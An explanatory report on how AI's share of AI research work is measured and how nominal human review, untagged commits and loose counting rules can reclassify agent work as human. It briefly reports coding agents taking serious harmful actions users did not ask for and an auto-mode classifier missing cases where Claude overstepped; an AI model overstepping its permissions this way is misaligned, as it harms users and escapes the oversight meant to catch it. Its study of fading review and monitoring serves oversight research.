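# Nominal human review and the reclassification of AI research work as human

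## How AI's share of AI research is counted, and where human review enters

Nominal human review is approval that a person gives to work without examining it closely enough to find errors or change the result. It has become an issue in AI research because the companies that build the most capable AI systems now use them to write code, run experiments and analyse results, and some publish figures for how much of the work AI does. Every such figure depends on a counting rule, which assigns each piece of work to AI, to people or to both. If the rule gives weight to a person's approval, name or supervision, someone who contributed almost nothing can cause AI's work to be counted as human work, or as work in which AI only helped.

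Outsiders care about the share because AI that does AI research may bring more capable AI sooner. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about eleven weeks with internal data from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks was roughly twice that of a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up was probably due to AI.

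### From a commit to a merge

Much of what developers publish concerns code, and reading it requires a few software terms. A codebase is all the code a team maintains. When a programmer changes it, the team's version-control software saves the change as a commit, which names an author (who wrote the change) and a committer (who entered it into the record). A pull request proposes adding one or more commits to the main codebase. Colleagues read the proposal, ask for revisions, and approve or refuse it. After approval, someone merges it, and everyone else then builds on the new code.

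An AI coding agent, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own, can now read the codebase, write the change, run the tests and open the pull request. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. The work left for people varies from one change to the next, and the published figures differ largely in which parts of that work they take into account.

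### Four things a person can do

Doing the work means typing the code, running the experiment or drawing the graph. Directing it means deciding what to attempt and steering while the work goes on, which can range from a one-line request in the morning to an instruction at every step. Approving it means letting the change through at the end, with the power to refuse. Answering for it means being the person colleagues go to when the code breaks, and whom an employer, a regulator or a court may hold responsible.

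Before coding agents, a programmer directed, did and answered for her own work, and a colleague approved it, so the author's name on a commit was a decent guide to every role except approval. With agents, the programmer no longer does all the work she directs and answers for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the company's own use of AI, gives an example. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years for the same job. Claude did the work, while the engineer directed it, at least by overseeing it, and presumably answers for it. Anthropic does not describe how closely anyone read the fixes. At ten minutes each, reading them would have taken about 133 hours, more than three working weeks.

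In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a group of Claude agents had worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The rubric measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%, though the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. By Anthropic's account, setting the direction was the only meaningful part a person played. The project was almost entirely AI work if one counts who did the research, but joint work if one counts who directed it.

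The usual term for these arrangements, "human in the loop," hides how much they differ, since it covers both an engineer who steers an agent for an afternoon and one who only clicks a button at the end of the day.

### Shares of code

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which reports that as of May 2026 Claude had authored more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when it released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview. A footnote defines the figure as the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company calls it conservative because the attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and because the lines not attributed to Claude include auto-generated code and other material that no person wrote by hand.

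The remaining 20% is a mixture of human lines, untraced lines by Claude and machine-made files, in proportions that Anthropic does not give, so it does not measure the human share. The same footnote gives a looser estimate from the company's leadership that Claude writes 90% or more of Anthropic's code, including scripts and experimental code.

This rule counts only who wrote the code. Lines that Claude writes are credited to Claude even if an engineer specified the change, read every line and argued with the agent for a day. Human approval therefore cannot change the figure, although a missing attribution tag can. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it while the engineer directed and reviewed. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the real productivity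 gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. It also reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

Other developers' figures are hard to compare with this one. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), who propose fourteen metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite Alphabet for the claim that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Comparing that with Anthropic's 80% requires knowing whether the two companies count the same kinds of line, and whether they credit the engineer or the AI with a line that the engineer accepted from an autocomplete tool and then edited. Chan and colleagues note that in practice many outputs will be part human and part AI, and that companies may have to build systems to track which part is which.

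According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher model by March 2028. That goal can't be converted into a share of research done by AI, because a model could fairly be called an AI researcher whether people direct it closely or hardly look at it.

### Epoch's scale

AI's share of code leaves out most of research, which also includes choosing experiments, watching training runs and deciding what the results mean. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) attempts to cover the rest. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, wanted something similar but much more detailed for the work of an AI laboratory. Its researchers listed over sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from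 0 to 5 by how far they thought current AI automates it. Anthropic's index, described below, labels the levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming, polishing of text | Works as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Large chunks of the task | Directs closely, makes the decisions, joins the pieces |
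| AL4 | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course, approves the output |
| AL5 | The whole task, end to end | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and invites others to find better ways of making them.

At the top of this scale, the levels differ mainly in what the person does. One job on Epoch's list is watching a training run and restoring it when it fails. If an agent notices a failure at night, finds the cause, restarts the run from a saved point and writes a log, all without human oversight, the task is at AL5. If an engineer oversaw the agent and approved its log the next morning, the task is at AL4. If she told the agent what to try at each alarm, it is at AL3. The restart and the log could be identical in all three cases, and the level would then depend on whether a person supervised the agent, directed it closely, or did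 neither.

A person reviews everything at AL2 and approves the output at AL4, so a sign-off alone does not determine a task's level. The level depends on how much that person looked at and steered, and the rubric has no unit for either.

Epoch's definition of AL5, the top level of the scale, allows "little or no human involvement". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a report on Anthropic's use of the scale, describes AL5 as work with no human in the loop. If an engineer approves the overnight log without opening it, the task is AL5 under Epoch's definition because she was barely involved, but AL4 under Mint's because she was in the loop. A laboratory that used the stricter definition and required a person to approve every merge would classify no merged code as AL5, even if its staff read none of it.

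### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure that applies Epoch's scale to its own work. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August (level AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached AL5.

If more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and 26% is at AL4, then about 64% or more is at AL3, where AI does large chunks of the work and a person directs it closely. Most of Anthropic's research work is therefore one level below the cutoff for the headline figure. If the raters had placed one in ten of those AL3 tasks a level higher, the AI-led share would have been above 32%.

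Anthropic built its index of AI's share of research work from internal records, including Slack messages and other documents, and had its own models do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes two difficulties that the company concedes: there is no standard method, and using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A third difficulty seems at least as serious for human review. The records contain what people wrote about the work, which may not show how carefully they reviewed it. "Looked through this, good to go" reads the same on Slack whether the writer spent two hours or twenty seconds, so a rater, human or machine, has to guess. Anthropic may have had better signals for many tasks, but if a rater mistook simple approval for close direction, the AI-led share would come out too low.

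Nominal human involvement can push the index in either direction. When a human nominally supervises work that AI did alone, the work drops from AL5 to AL4, which raises the share that AI "leads" but hides the AI's autonomy. When a human nominally directs work that AI led, the work drops from AL4 to AL3, which lowers that share.

### One thousand changes

An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. A laboratory merges 1,000 changes in a month. People wrote 100 of them, AI wrote 300 under close human direction, and AI led the other 600, working from high-level requests. A person approved every change. Reviewers examined 150 of the AI-led changes in depth and gave the other 450 a glance or less.

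| Counting rule | AI's changes | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship: AI's share is whatever AI wrote | 300 + 600 = 900 | 90% |
| AI-led work: only AL4 counts | 600 | 60% |
| AI-led work, but in-depth review makes a change collaborative | 600 − 150 = 450 | 45% |
| Any human approval makes a change human | 0 | 0% |

All four shares describe the same month, so a laboratory could publish 90% and 60% together without contradiction. Anthropic has done something close to this with its figures of 80% for merged lines and 26% for AI-led work, which measure different roles and cover different months and kinds of work.

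On Epoch's wording, the 150 changes reviewed in depth probably stay at AL4 and the share stays at 60%, because the description of AL4 already includes a person who corrects course and approves. Checking work afterwards is also different from steering it. The 45% rule still has a fair argument in its favor, since a reviewer who examines a change closely and could have rejected it has had a real effect on what the codebase contains. But if the laboratory adopts that rule and nobody can test how deep a review went, it can cut its AI-led share from 45% to zero by describing the other 450 approvals as in-depth reviews too, even though the agents and reviewers would have done exactly the same work.

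Nobody would defend the 0% rule if it were stated outright. In practice, softer wording introduces it. For example, readers may take a statement that people approve all code to mean that people are responsible for its content in some fuller sense.

AI's share also depends on whether changes or lines are counted. If the AI-led changes averaged 200 lines, the closely directed ones 100 and the human ones 50, the month's 1,000 changes would total 155,000 lines. Counted by lines, AI's share by authorship would be 97% and the AI-led share 77%.

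### Who gains from a high figure, and who from a low one

At present, developers mostly benefit from reporting that AI does much of their work. Anthropic sells coding agents, so saying that its own engineers let Claude write most of their code is strong advertising. In November 2026 it was also preparing for a stock-market flotation that could be the largest ever, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Chan and colleagues expect organisations whose AI does well on research tasks to share the results for marketing and recruiting, and to omit weak results or report them selectively. Today's figures are therefore, if anything, likely to overstate AI's share, and nominal review has little to do with that.

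The balance would change if a high share put developers at a disadvantage, as some existing proposals would make it do. IFP, an American policy think tank, proposes setting thresholds on the automated research activities most likely to pose severe risks. A developer that crossed one would have incentives to shift resources from those activities to other work, such as spreading existing AI through the economy. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that governments will mandate minimum levels of human involvement. Anthropic has set itself a threshold based on the pace of its research, not AI's share of it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own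 AI development.

If the invented laboratory were under a legal cap of 50% on AI-led work, its 60% share would exceed the cap. To comply honestly, it would need people to closely direct at least another 100 changes a month, which would take skilled time and slow the agents down. It could instead count in-depth review as collaboration, which would lower its reported share to 45%. This only requires changing a definition, so the effect of a limit on the share would depend heavily on what counts as review.

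Apart from their companies' motives, researchers could have reputational reasons to understate AI's part in important decisions, as Chan and colleagues note. A scientist who wants credit for a research direction may not record that Claude suggested it. This could happen without a company policy or any coordination, and the understatement would carry over into any index built from what staff write down.

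This argument is about incentives, and there is no publicly documented case of a developer relabelling AI's research work as human to report a lower share. The closest case is METR's criticism of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which concerned how fast the work was going, not whether Anthropic had credited AI's work to people. METR compared the public version of the report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

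The episode shows that a developer can have reasons to disclose less than it knows about automation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and risked showing other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Gaps in Anthropic's attribution of code also lower its reported share, but the company disclosed those gaps alongside its leadership's higher estimate of 90% or more, which would be odd if it wanted to look less automated than it is.

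## Approval without examination

Review can become nominal even at a company that doesn't want to hide AI's role and whose reviewers all mean to do the job properly. Suppose an engineer reads each of the ten changes she reviews a week. Her colleagues start using coding agents, and soon she gets twenty a week. Most are fine, but she knows less about each one because the colleague who opened it did not write it and can't always explain it. When an AI reviewer has already marked a change clean and somebody is waiting for the merge, she approves it without reading it closely. The approval looks the same in the log as one she spent an hour on a year earlier.

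Researchers have good evidence on the growth in volume and some on how attention fades over repeated approvals. They have much less on how an AI reviewer's verdict affects the person who looks at the change afterwards.

### More code for the same reviewers

The fullest record comes from a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's pull-request history and AI usage logs, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

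The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests that had | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
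| Human approval with no comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number he approved without comment roughly doubled. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 310 by the end. Applying the shares to these volumes gives a rough estimate that the number without a comment from a human reviewer rose from about 61 to about 245.

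A reviewer who studies a change for half an hour and finds nothing wrong may approve it without comment, so a silent approval isn't necessarily a nominal one. Only other evidence, such as time records, could separate the two cases. But if reviewers had read the added changes as closely as the old ones, they should have commented on at least a few of them, unless the new changes were much cleaner. The median length of a change had also risen from 35 lines to 61.

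He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label drew about 9% more human comments than the others and were just as likely to get a human review. So the company's reviewers seem to have given less attention to everything they were sent, not to AI's work in particular.

Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares the GitHub repositories of 224 organisations in the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents came into wide use, with the same repositories in the three quarters up to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate on pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. At those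 rates, nearly three times as much code would get between the same number of comments as before and about 30% more. The calculation is crude, because it multiplies a median by a pooled average, but it agrees with the three commented reviews a month at the software company. In both places, people seem to have spread a roughly fixed amount of attention over more code.

Comments per line are an imperfect measure of attention, because the rate will fall if AI writes wordier code, even when reviewers read just as carefully. The "no AI" group also probably contains a good deal of AI work that left no trace. Still, the share of those pull requests with a formal human review stayed at about 80% throughout, so a project that tracked only whether a review took place would have seen no change.

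The comparable figures for the big AI developers are not public. Anthropic's remark that human code review has become a new bottleneck suggests, on its face, that review there is not failing, though it is sometimes read as a sign that it is. Review would not hold anything up if staff approved everything on sight, so at least some people are still taking the time to look. The bottleneck also puts the company under pressure to relieve it. The company can train more reviewers, merge fewer changes, hand the reading to an AI system, or let people approve faster. The last two are easier in the short run.

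### Most of what reviewers see is fine

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude lays out before starting a task. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people think when the question seems to deserve it, and that many of them click through the smaller prompts by reflex.

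The approval rate can't by itself establish that users approve commands without examining them. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them. The comparison with plans is suggestive, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and a user may reject one because she prefers a different approach. Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a nuisance. 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

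Anthropic ran an experiment to test whether people notice dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment, and partway through each session the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

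This is close to a direct measurement of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions, because the machine suggested the command and the tester only had to refuse it. The study also supports its publisher's own product. Anthropic published it to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with auto mode, in which an automated classifier decides whether a command may run, and it reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and nothing of their own was at risk. An engineer guarding her own production database would probably do better than 13.6%.

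Low stakes can't easily explain the decline from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same all session. Boredom is the obvious explanation, but the people who click fastest may also see the most prompts, so the 50-prompt group may have contained more careless testers to begin with. Most testers missed the command even early on, so boredom can account for only part of the failure.

Reviewing a pull request takes longer than answering a permission prompt, and it usually concerns a colleague's work. The reviewer's name also stays attached to the review. For these reasons, I would not apply the 13.6% figure to code review.

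Experience probably teaches people to stop looking here too. If one item in a thousand is bad, a reviewer who approves everything is right 999 times, and she gets no sign from those cases that she wasn't really checking. Trust also grows with use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from Anthropic's usage data, that new Claude Code users approve about 20% of sessions fully automatically and that experienced users give the agent more freedom.

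### The reviewer can't say what is wrong

A reviewer needs a reason to refuse a change, and finding one requires knowing the surrounding code. The reviewer can ask a colleague why she wrote a change a certain way, but if an agent wrote it, she may not know. Anthropic says Claude's 800 error fixes would have taken a person so long partly because people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar context in their heads. A person reviewing those fixes would need much of the same context.

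Chan and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because researchers who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors. Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, provide some support for this. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code than those who learned without it, and on average they weren't significantly faster. Because the participants were learning something new, the results are better evidence about whether future reviewers will acquire these skills than about whether current experts are losing them.

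A few people at the laboratories describe the loss in their own work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore and that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models even to perceive what is going on. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are individual remarks, and nobody has published data on how common the experience is.

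### An AI reviewer has already passed it

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. It found no recorded review on 61% of them. Of those with a review, 59% had only AI reviewers, 10% had only human reviewers, and 31% had both, so about 16% of all the pull requests had a recorded human review.

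Many of the repositories behind that figure may review very little of anything. In repositories that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, Duma and colleagues found that people reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and about 31% of the human ones. The reviews differed in form, however. Among the pull requests that got a review, people did it without AI for 25% of the human-written ones and 8% of the agent-written ones. About 26% of the human comments on agents' work in these repositories were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of those on human work.

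Telling an agent to fix a failing test is involvement, since it steers the work, but it doesn't require reading the code. Some of the remaining comments don't show examination either, because the study's category for them includes "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and plain thanks. But a missing review record doesn't prove that nobody looked, since a developer working alone may read everything her agent wrote before she opens the pull request.

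*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also reports mixed results. Half of agents' pull requests received no review comments, against 38% of human ones. But in the average project, the shares merged with no human review were fairly close, at 34.5% for agents and 30.5% for people. Depending on which defensible method is used, projects are either handling agents' work in their ordinary reviews or leaving most of it to the agent's own operator or to nobody. If the operator is the only reviewer, the person who requested the change also approves it, and nobody independent checks it.

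Anthropic ran its automated Claude reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. This result is useful, but it doesn't show that Claude reviews code better than people do. The sample included only bugs that had got past the checks in place at the time, because the bugs that human reviewers stopped never caused incidents. Any new check would look good against that sample. A fair comparison would also need to include the bugs that people caught and Claude would have missed, as well as the number of false alarms.

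The same figure implies that about two-thirds of those bugs would have passed the automated reviewer too. The next reviewer can still add something if she takes the pass to mean that the easy mistakes are gone and looks for harder ones. But if she takes it to mean that the change is clean, she approves it on the AI's verdict without examining the code. At the software company, human comments became rarer as AI reviews spread, which fits reviewers relying on the AI's verdict, but the volume of work was also rising and could explain the decline alone. None of these studies gave reviewers the same changes with and without an AI verdict, so the verdict's effect remains an inference.

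Older research suggests that the bias is not fixed. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Mosier and colleagues (1996) found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. An engineer who expects to explain a change next week will probably read it, but one who approves forty changes a week, each already passed by an AI reviewer, may reasonably doubt that anyone will ever ask about them.

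### Careful review slows everyone down

Careful review was slow at the software company. He and colleagues found that, before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human review with comments took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge or closure. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because a growing share skipped commented review. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Human reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept up with its output by routing work around them.

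The company's target also encouraged quick approval, because it counted merged pull requests. Requesting changes delayed a merge, and careful reading did not count towards the target. He and colleagues did not test whether individual reviewers responded to this incentive, and a reviewer may approve a change simply because she doesn't want to hold up a colleague. Slower reviewers can feel that they are the problem even if the company never tells anyone to read less.

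### Why flat revert rates don't settle it

He and colleagues looked for later signs that reviewers were letting more bad code through and found few. Developers' merge rates barely changed, and the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers who opened AI-labelled pull requests opened more bug fixes in the following week, but they also opened more new features, and the difference between the two was too small to distinguish from zero.

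The merge rate is almost useless as a measure of review, because reviewers who approve everything will produce a high one. The revert rate is more informative, but it measures how many faults got through and were then noticed, which depends on the quality of the code as well as on the reviewing. Suppose people write 1,000 changes, 40 of which contain a serious fault, and careful reviewers catch half of those faults. Now suppose agents write 1,000 changes, 20 of which contain a serious fault, and nobody reads any of them. Twenty faults get through in both cases, so the revert rates could be identical despite the difference in review.

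A revert also requires someone to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change, and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. People who understand the code less well are less able to do each of these. Faults are especially hard to notice in research code, because a script that computes a slightly wrong number will often run without an error. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw that reaches a trained model may be undetectable, and that fixing it requires retraining the model.

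He et al. claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They note that the company may have put the AI label on safer changes, and that their measures cover a short period and miss lasting damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. Their claim seems right and is good news for the company, but it leaves open whether reviewers examined the merged changes at all before approving them.

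### When light review makes sense

Reviewers may be right to read less. Reading a change is worthwhile if the chance that it contains a fault, times the chance that reading would find the fault, times the damage the fault would do, exceeds the cost of the reader's time. Suppose one change in 100 has a fault, a careful reader finds half of them, and a typical fault costs $5,000 to fix. Reading then saves an average of $25 per change. If it takes half an hour of an engineer's time, costing perhaps $75, the company loses money by requiring it. If the fault could do $1 million of damage, reading saves $5,000 per change and is well worth the cost.

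People correct agents less often as the agents improve. Anthropic reports that its staff correct or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, and that many, though not all, of them think its code is now about as good as human code. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that more capable systems could make fewer errors than people and so need less oversight. They add that agents' detailed logs make their work easier to audit than a person's. Some companies appear to have already concluded that agents need less oversight. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says Anthropic is at a stage that Bodkin and colleagues summarize as automated checks covering the work and people stepping in only for exceptions.

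An automated check may also be better than a tired person. Besides its experiment, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of the sessions in which people approved each action, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came only from users who had agreed to share data, a model did the grading, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work, so the gap isn't a reliable estimate of how much harm auto mode prevents. Still, the case for the classifier over the kind of approval people actually give is fairly strong.

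The argument for light review depends on knowing the fault rate, which is its weak point. Someone has to examine at least a sample of the work closely to know that one change in 100 is faulty and not one in ten, so if everyone reviews lightly, nobody knows the rate. Anthropic's figures for Claude's rising success rate on coding tasks come from a Claude model that judges the sessions. The damage a fault can do also varies enormously. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and when it introduced auto mode, it acknowledged that the classifier had missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped. Anthropic wrote that for someone who did check every action carefully, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression".

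Suppose, though, that a laboratory samples its agents' work, knows the fault rate, reads the dangerous changes closely and glances at the rest. This would be a sensible use of limited attention, not negligence, but it would not make the glanced-at changes any more human. The laboratory could glance at them because the agent didn't need a person's help with them, which is close to what it means for AI to lead the work. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the definition of AI-led work (AL4) requires a person to approve the output but not to understand it. An engineer who studies one change in twenty may be running excellent quality control, but the other nineteen are still at least AI-led, and some may belong at AL5.

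## Agent work committed under a human's name

When a person approves an agent's pull request with little review, the agent's name may still be on it, so anyone counting later can see that the agent did the work. But often the commit carries only the name of the engineer whose computer the agent was running on. A metric based on commit authorship will then count the work as hers, however well she reviewed it.

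Agent work can end up recorded under a human's name without anyone lying. Programmers keep commit records mainly to find out what changed and whom to ask about it, and a person's name serves that purpose well.

### What a commit records

Most teams use Git, a version-control system that by default copies a commit's author and committer from the settings on the computer in use. Git doesn't check either name, so a user can enter any name she likes.

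People can add more names at the end of the commit's message. A "Co-authored-by" line credits a second contributor. In projects that follow the Linux kernel's practice, a "Signed-off-by" line means that the signer accepts the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that she has the right to contribute the code under the project's licence. The certificate also covers code that she wrote only in part and code that someone else passed to her, so she can sign it truthfully even if she wrote none of the code.

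| Entry | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The name in Git's settings, or one that somebody typed in | Whether that person devised or wrote the change |
| Committer | The name in the settings of whoever entered the commit | Whether that person read it |
| Co-authored-by | A person or a tool added a second name | How much each contributed |
| Signed-off-by | A named person vouches for the right to submit the code | Who produced it |
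| Account that opened the pull request | Whose login the request came from | Whether a person or an agent was using the login |

A small edit to the kernel's documentation shows how little these names reveal, even when only people are involved. Kernel developers email their changes to each other as patches, and Jonathan Corbet maintains the documentation. Corbet (2026, *coding-assistants*) posted a patch that removed six lines and added two. Christian Brauner is listed as its author, Brauner and Corbet both signed it off, and three other developers are listed as reviewers. Corbet mentions in his covering note that he simplified the patch's message, so the explanation under Brauner's name is partly Corbet's editing, which the patch itself doesn't show.

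### How the agent drops out

Suppose an engineer starts a coding agent on her laptop and goes to lunch. The agent writes a change and commits it using her Git settings, so Git records her as both author and committer. It then uploads the change and opens a pull request with her login. Some agents add a co-author line with their own name, but users can generally switch this off. The line can also disappear if a colleague combines the commits and edits the message when merging the request.

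People can trace where a line of code came from with git blame, a command that shows the last commit to change it. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that the command can't show whether a human, an AI or both made the change.

The record can also credit the agent with human work. If an engineer rewrites nearly all of the agent's code, the line naming the agent as co-author may still stay on the commit.

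*Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports on a June 2025 talk by the kernel developer Sasha Levin about using large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind coding agents) on the kernel. One of Levin's examples was a patch credited to him in version 6.15. In *No disclosure for LLM-generated patch?*, a reader, lucaswerkmeister (2025), quoted Corbet's description of the patch as "entirely written by an LLM, changelog included" and asked why Levin hadn't disclosed this when he posted it. The kernel had no AI-tagging rule at the time, and Levin was describing the patch in public, so he was hardly concealing it. But anyone who measured AI's share of version 6.15 from author names would have counted the patch as his.

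### Shares calculated from commits

Morph's *Agent Trace* (2026), a vendor's guide to one proposed remedy, gives an example. A developer, Jane, commits 200 lines she wrote, 150 that Claude generated and 50 that Claude suggested and she edited. A count by commit author attributes all 400 lines to Jane. A count by who produced the text gives Claude 37.5%, or 50% if the edited lines are included. If Jane's tool adds a co-author line, and the metric counts every commit with such a line as AI's, Claude's share is 100%.

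None of these percentages measures who had the idea. Jane may have told Claude exactly what its 150 lines should do, or Claude may have proposed the whole change.

Across many commits, missing tags matter most. If people rarely tag human work as AI work, the tagged share is roughly the true AI share multiplied by the proportion of AI work that gets a tag. The same calculation applies to Anthropic's 80% figure, which has attribution gaps. If the company's system catches 95% of Claude's lines, an attributed share of 80% means that Claude wrote about 84%. If it catches 90%, the true share is about 89%. The difference hardly matters to a reader who only wants to know whether Claude writes most of the code, but it would matter to a regulator who had set a limit of 85%.

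Estimates from outside the companies are much weaker. In March 2026 Morph relayed an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that AI-generated code accounted for about 4% of public GitHub commits. Morph also put Claude Code's output at 135,000 commits a day. That is about 5% of GitHub's daily total of 2.7 million, based on Anthropic's figure of roughly one billion commits in 2025. The 4% estimate could therefore reflect little more than Claude Code's commits.

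According to Anthropic, GitHub was receiving 275 million commits a week by mid-2026, about fourteen times the 2025 average. People didn't start doing fourteen times as much work, so agents probably account for most of the increase, whether or not their commits are tagged. This is a rough inference, since agents may split work into smaller commits than people do, and other automated programs also commit to GitHub. Even so, an AI share anywhere near 4% seems implausible.

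A classifier, a program that guesses from the code itself whether AI wrote it, can find work that nobody tagged. It also makes mistakes in both directions, and the share it flags has to be corrected for them:

flagged share = AI share × detection rate + human share × false-alarm rate

Suppose a classifier detects 80% of AI commits, wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and flags 12% of a project's commits in total. The true AI share is about 9%. If the classifier actually flags 10% of human commits, the true share is only about 3%. An estimate published without the detection and false-alarm rates is therefore close to useless when the flagged share is small. Rates measured on last year's models may also not hold for this year's.

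### The Linux kernel's tag

The Linux kernel's developers tried to correct the record with a rule. The original version of the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, released with Linux 7.0 in early 2026, barred AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line because only a human can legally certify the certificate of origin. The person submitting the patch had to review all the AI-generated code, sign it off and take full responsibility for it. The document also asked for a separate "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and the model version.

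Few people complied at first. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, found the tag on 31 commits in version 7.0, and on 105 of the more than 12,000 then waiting for 7.1. By the 7.3 cycle it was on 1,884 of 18,533 commits, about 10%, according to LWN figures in Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). The increase doesn't show that AI use grew, because the rule was new in 7.0 and developers were still finding out about it.

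Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed in October 2026 that about 90% of contributors use LLMs. He was estimating people and LWN counted patches, so the difference between their figures doesn't show how many tags are missing. A developer may use an LLM to understand a bug and then write the fix by hand. But LWN's count alone is consistent with almost any level of AI use. If AI helped with 20% of the patches, about half of those had a tag. If it helped with 90%, about one in nine did.

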